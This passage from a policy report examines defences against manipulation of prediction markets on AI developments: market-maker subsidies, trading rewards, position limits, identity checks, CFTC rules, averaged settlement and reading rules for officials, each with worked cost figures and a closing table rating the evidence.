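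The sponsor usually loses less than the maximum. If the market closes at 80% and that is the right probability, the average loss is about $1,930. The maximum is higher when the market opens at other odds. It is b × ln 10, about $23,000, for a long shot that opens at 10%, and b × ln 19, about $29,400, for a question with 19 possible winners that all start with equal odds. Polymarket listed that many for the best model at the end of June 2026.

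Every cost in the table rises in proportion to b.

| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Stake to push a correct 50% to 60% | Manipulator's expected loss | Stake to undo the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $693 | $223 | $20 | $182 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $2,231 | $204 | $1,823 |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | $22,314 | $2,041 | $18,232 |
| $1 million | $693,147 | $223,144 | $20,411 | $182,322 |

The sponsor risks about $34 for every dollar that a single ten-point push costs the manipulator. If the sponsor wants the manipulator to lose $50,000, enough to cancel a half-point gain in the chance of winning a decision worth $10 million, the subsidy required depends on how often the push must be repeated. If one push is enough, b must be about $2.45 million, and the sponsor could lose $1.7 million. If other traders undo the push every day and the manipulator has to repeat it 30 times, b can be about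 $82,000, and the sponsor could lose $57,000. A subsidy is thus a much better defense when people are already watching the contract.

Manipulators' losses help pay for the subsidy. If the right price is 30% and a manipulator holds the contract at 60% until it closes, a sponsor who opened the market at 50% makes about $1,000 on average under a logarithmic market scoring rule with the liquidity parameter b at $10,000. The sponsor profits even though the forecast is useless, so a sponsor's profit or loss is no guide to whether the market worked.

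Subsidies can also reward insiders and the fastest traders instead of people who research the question. Suppose a release-date contract stands at 40% and an engineer knows that the launch will happen. Buying until the price reaches 99% earns the engineer about $9,000 with b at $10,000, and ten times that with b at $100,000. If no insider buys, the first program to read the company's announcement earns the same profit. Subsidies work better for questions that outsiders can research, such as next year's benchmark scores, than for questions that depend on one company's internal schedule.

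A subsidized market needs a sponsor who wants the forecast enough to pay for it. Most people who read the price pay nothing, and platforms earn fees from trading, so they have reason to spend their money on sports before slow questions about AI. An AI company could afford to sponsor contracts about itself, but it would then choose the questions, the opening price and b, and if it chose a small b, the price would be cheap to push. A government agency that intends to consult the forecasts is a more natural sponsor. Fifty yes-or-no questions with b at $100,000 would cost it at most about $3.5 million if they all opened at 50%. Empiricrafting has called for better-funded markets on AI's effects, which suggests that no agency has offered to sponsor them.

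### Rewards for trading

Exchanges often pay for liquidity by rewarding people who trade a lot or leave offers standing. Whether this adds depth depends on how the reward is designed. If an exchange pays half a cent for every share traded and charges no fee, someone who trades 100,000 shares with a partner can collect $500 without taking any risk. Paying for standing offers avoids this problem, but a trader who uses large offers to hold a price in place, as Trader B did on Intrade in 2012, would earn the same reward as an honest dealer.

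The CFTC's staff addressed these schemes in a letter of 12 August 2026. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, a law firm summary by Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), reports that the staff expect each exchange to work out what behavior a reward might encourage and to design its surveillance accordingly. The staff single out wash trading and prearranged trades that exploit volume thresholds and rebates. They also warn against unlimited rebates, stipends that guarantee a market maker a profit, and special treatment for a market maker affiliated with the exchange. Exchanges had until 14 September to amend programs they had already filed.

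The warning about guaranteed profits is directly relevant to manipulation, because a trader whose losses the exchange covers can move a price at no cost. The letter is guidance for exchanges registered in the US, so it does not cover Polymarket's international platform.

### Limits on position size

A position limit works by reducing a large trader's share of the money. In the simulation by Smart and colleagues, the price error depends on that share. If 100 honest traders have $1,000 each, a manipulator with $67,000 would distort the price by 20 points by betting as if the event were certain. Limiting every trader's stake to $1,000 would reduce the error to half a point.

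A manipulator can get around a limit by opening more accounts, and with 20 of them the error rises back to about eight points. Limits also restrict the people who would correct the price. In a market as deep as the typical technology contract, undoing a push from 50% to 60% takes about $14,100. One well-informed trader could supply that, but under a $500 limit like Iowa's it would take 29 traders. Limits help most where many people are ready to trade and the exchange knows who they are.

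No experiment has varied the position limit while holding everything else constant. The effects of attempts to manipulate prices faded within about a day on the Iowa Electronic Markets, and PredictIt performed well in 2024, but both exchanges differed from the large platforms in many ways besides their position limits.

A Kalshi filing with the CFTC sets "position accountability levels", which are softer than fixed limits because the exchange can decide whether to restrict members who go above them. A trader with a good explanation may be able to keep a large position, but the levels' effect depends on how often the exchange steps in. In March 2026 the CFTC was still asking whether limits or accountability levels should apply to event contracts, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

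### Knowing who is trading

Kalshi collects addresses and partial Social Security numbers from its customers, and in June 2026 it began asking some of them where they work. It gives each new market a risk score, and a score above a set threshold triggers the employment requirement (Quartz, 2026). The score takes into account whether a contract concerns a company's performance figures or a product release, and whether the outcome depends on "a decision by a single individual or opaque group with broad discretion" (The Washington Times, 2026). The safeguards Kalshi announced in March were for politics and sports (Venable, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny*, 2026).

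Contracts on AI release dates and on whether a company announces AGI fit both descriptions. Leaderboard contracts are harder to classify, since thousands of people cast the votes but a few companies decide which models to enter. In principle, the new check could stop an OpenAI engineer from betting on OpenAI. But the crypto site HODL FM reports that customers state their employer themselves and that Kalshi verifies the answer only if it opens an investigation. An engineer can lie or ask someone else to place the bet. A public relations firm that buys contracts on a client to raise their price would pass the check without lying.

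Polymarket's position is more awkward because it runs two platforms. In March 2026 it barred people from betting on events they can influence. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that the rule covers both the US exchange and the offshore platform, where most of the trading happens. Polymarket has to apply the rule to pseudonymous wallets offshore. Executives told the Associated Press that the US exchange is kept separate from the international one. Sweet (2026), in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, reports that the company has hired a compliance officer and that former Justice Department and FBI officials now run enforcement and surveillance. Sweet also notes that Americans regularly got around the ban on using the offshore site.

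Identity checks can fail. Torpey (2026), in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that fraudsters hit nearly 500 users of Polymarket's US exchange in late July. Anyone who tried to open an account with an existing customer's personal details, such as a stolen Social Security number, was let into that customer's account. The sums stolen were reportedly small, but the same flaw would have let a manipulator trade under other people's names.

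The CFTC will soon see more of this information itself. On 23 November 2026 it approved a final rule on data reporting for certain fully collateralized event contracts, in which traders pay their maximum possible loss up front (announcement reprinted in Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The CFTC could use these records to find that 20 accounts belong to one person, which it cannot learn from price data alone, but not to find that 20 different people are trading on one person's instructions.

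### Surveillance and the listing rule

US law requires an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and to monitor trading to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of settlement. An exchange can satisfy the first requirement by self-certifying the contract. The certification must arrive at least one business day before trading starts, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a March notice asking for public comment.

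That procedure dates from a time when exchanges listed far fewer event contracts. They listed about five a year from 2006 to 2020 and certified about 1,600 in 2025. Macey and Enriques, citing a later CFTC document, give a figure of more than 8,000 for May 2026 alone. The last two counts may not use the same definition, but 8,000 a month is roughly 400 each working day, too many for an exchange or a regulator to examine individually.

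On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff gave exchanges more specific advice, which Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* summarizes. The staff advised exchanges to monitor all trading in real time, avoid overly broad wording, name the data source that will settle the contract, and assess how well that source resists manipulation. They also advised exchanges to consider whether a contract that depends on one person or a small group invites abuse. The staff had sports mainly in mind and recommended that exchanges consult leagues, share information with them and use their official data. An exchange could make a similar arrangement with Arena to match suspicious votes on its leaderboard with suspicious bets.

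Kalshi reported that in the first quarter of 2026 it opened more than 150 investigations, blocked more than 100 suspected insider trades and made 20 referrals to law enforcement, according to Roy, in *Kalshi rolls out mandatory employer disclosures to curb insider trading*. These figures don't show how well its surveillance works, because they don't include how many improper trades went through or how many of the blocked trades were legitimate.

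Macey and Enriques would rely less on catching wrongdoers and more on having exchanges and the CFTC exclude contracts whose outcomes traders can influence, which they call "corruption-prone." Their model is life insurance law, which has long refused to enforce a policy on a stranger's life instead of waiting to prosecute a murder. Lawfully informed traders could bet on all other contracts.

The proposal would probably exclude contracts on AI release dates and AGI announcements. It would still allow contracts on broader outcomes that no single person controls, such as the number of people employed as programmers in 2028, which would be more useful to a government. Nobody has tested the proposal, and it would not stop someone from pushing the price of a permitted contract. Excluded contracts could also move offshore, where the same journalists would quote them.

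### Settling on an average

Changing how a contract settles is the best-tested defense against manipulation. When Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contract on a 60-second average instead of a single reading, the signs of manipulation almost vanished. In general, a push lasting a tenth of the averaging period moves the average a tenth as much as it moves the price.

Contracts on AI leaderboards need to average over a longer period than a minute. If a contract used the average of 30 daily readings, a company that reached first place for one day would change only one of them. But false votes stay in the ranking, so an attacker could cast them in the first week and distort every later reading. Averaging would hardly help against this, and auditing the votes before settlement would be better protection. Averaging also changes the question from who leads at the end of the month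 to who led during it, and the contract would need to make this clear.

### Rules for people who read prices

An official or editor cannot change an exchange's rules but can decide how to use its prices, for example by taking the median of seven daily readings. A push that lasts up to three days then has little effect, however large it is. To change the median, a manipulator must hold the price for four days. In a typical technology contract where traders undo each push daily, this raises the manipulator's expected loss from about $1,580 to $6,300. The median is also slower to reflect real news. If news lifts a price from 40% to 80%, the median may not show it for four days, so a reader should also see the current price and ask what explains any gap.

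Averaging prices over time resembles the Bitcoin change, but nobody has tested it on readers. It also fails when a manipulated price persists. Most of the price changes that Rasooly and Rozzi made on Manifold would still have shown up in a seven-day average.

Readers can check a market's price against other forecasts. In 2012, for example, Intrade's price for Obama was visibly out of line with Betfair's. To get past this check, a manipulator has to move several prices at once. That costs more, but in the Iowa experiments price changes lasted longer when the experimenters moved two related contracts. The check works only if the contracts mean the same thing, and Kalshi's and Polymarket's monthly AI contracts often do not. The forecasts must also be independent. An AI forecaster that has seen the market price will probably return something close to it, so the reader should ask for an estimate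 made without it.

Publishing a market's depth beside its price would help readers judge how much to trust the price. Depth here means the money needed to move the price five points in each direction, averaged over several days. Neither volume nor the liquidity that websites list measures this. A newspaper might print "42%; middle value this week 41%; $3,000 would raise it five points; Kalshi 38%". The laboratory evidence that depth helps readers is slight. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the forecasters who did best watched the standing offers and mostly ignored prices. Manipulators can post offers they mean to cancel, which is a reason to average the depth as well as the price.

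Decisions should not depend on a single fixed price threshold. In the earlier example of a review triggered at 50%, pushing the price up from 48% cost the manipulator only about $62 on average. If the agency instead drew the threshold at random between 40% and 60% after reading the price, the same two-point push would raise the chance of a review by only ten percentage points. To make the review certain, the manipulator would have to push the price to 60%, at an expected loss of about $2,270. A response that grows gradually with the price has a similar effect.

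These rules multiply the cost of manipulation, but in a thin market the cost is still a few thousand dollars. A written rule for when to discount a price, set in advance, also helps protect an agency against unwarranted distrust of the market. At Exeter, suspicious managers would have done better by always following the highest price, and an official who dislikes a forecast can always call it manipulated.

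| Defense | Type of manipulation it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged settlement | Settlement manipulation by a short push | Strong for Bitcoin contracts; untested on AI leaderboards |
| Deeper market | Price manipulation | Mixed: busier Manifold markets recovered faster, but liquid markets are not reliably more accurate |
| Sponsor's subsidy | Price manipulation | Exact arithmetic for the costs; no field test of its effect on manipulation |
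| Rewards for standing offers | Price manipulation | Reasoned only; badly designed rewards encourage wash trading |
| Position limits | Price manipulation by a large trader | Simulation, plus loose comparisons between exchanges |
| Identity checks | Wash trading, insider trading and evasion of position limits | Useful to investigators in the Google case; effect on prices untested |
| Employer disclosure | Insider trading and settlement manipulation by staff | Reasoned only |
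| Surveillance | All four types | Kalshi's own counts, with no measure of what it missed |
| Refusing contracts that traders can influence | Settlement manipulation | Reasoned only |
| Averages or middle values over days | Price manipulation that fades | Reasoned only |
| Comparison with other platforms and forecasts | Price manipulation on one platform | Suggestive: Intrade in 2012 and the Metaculus comparison on Manifold |
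| Depth published beside the price | Price manipulation, and wash trading that inflates volume | Weak: one laboratory experiment |
| No single threshold | Price manipulation timed to a decision | Arithmetic only |
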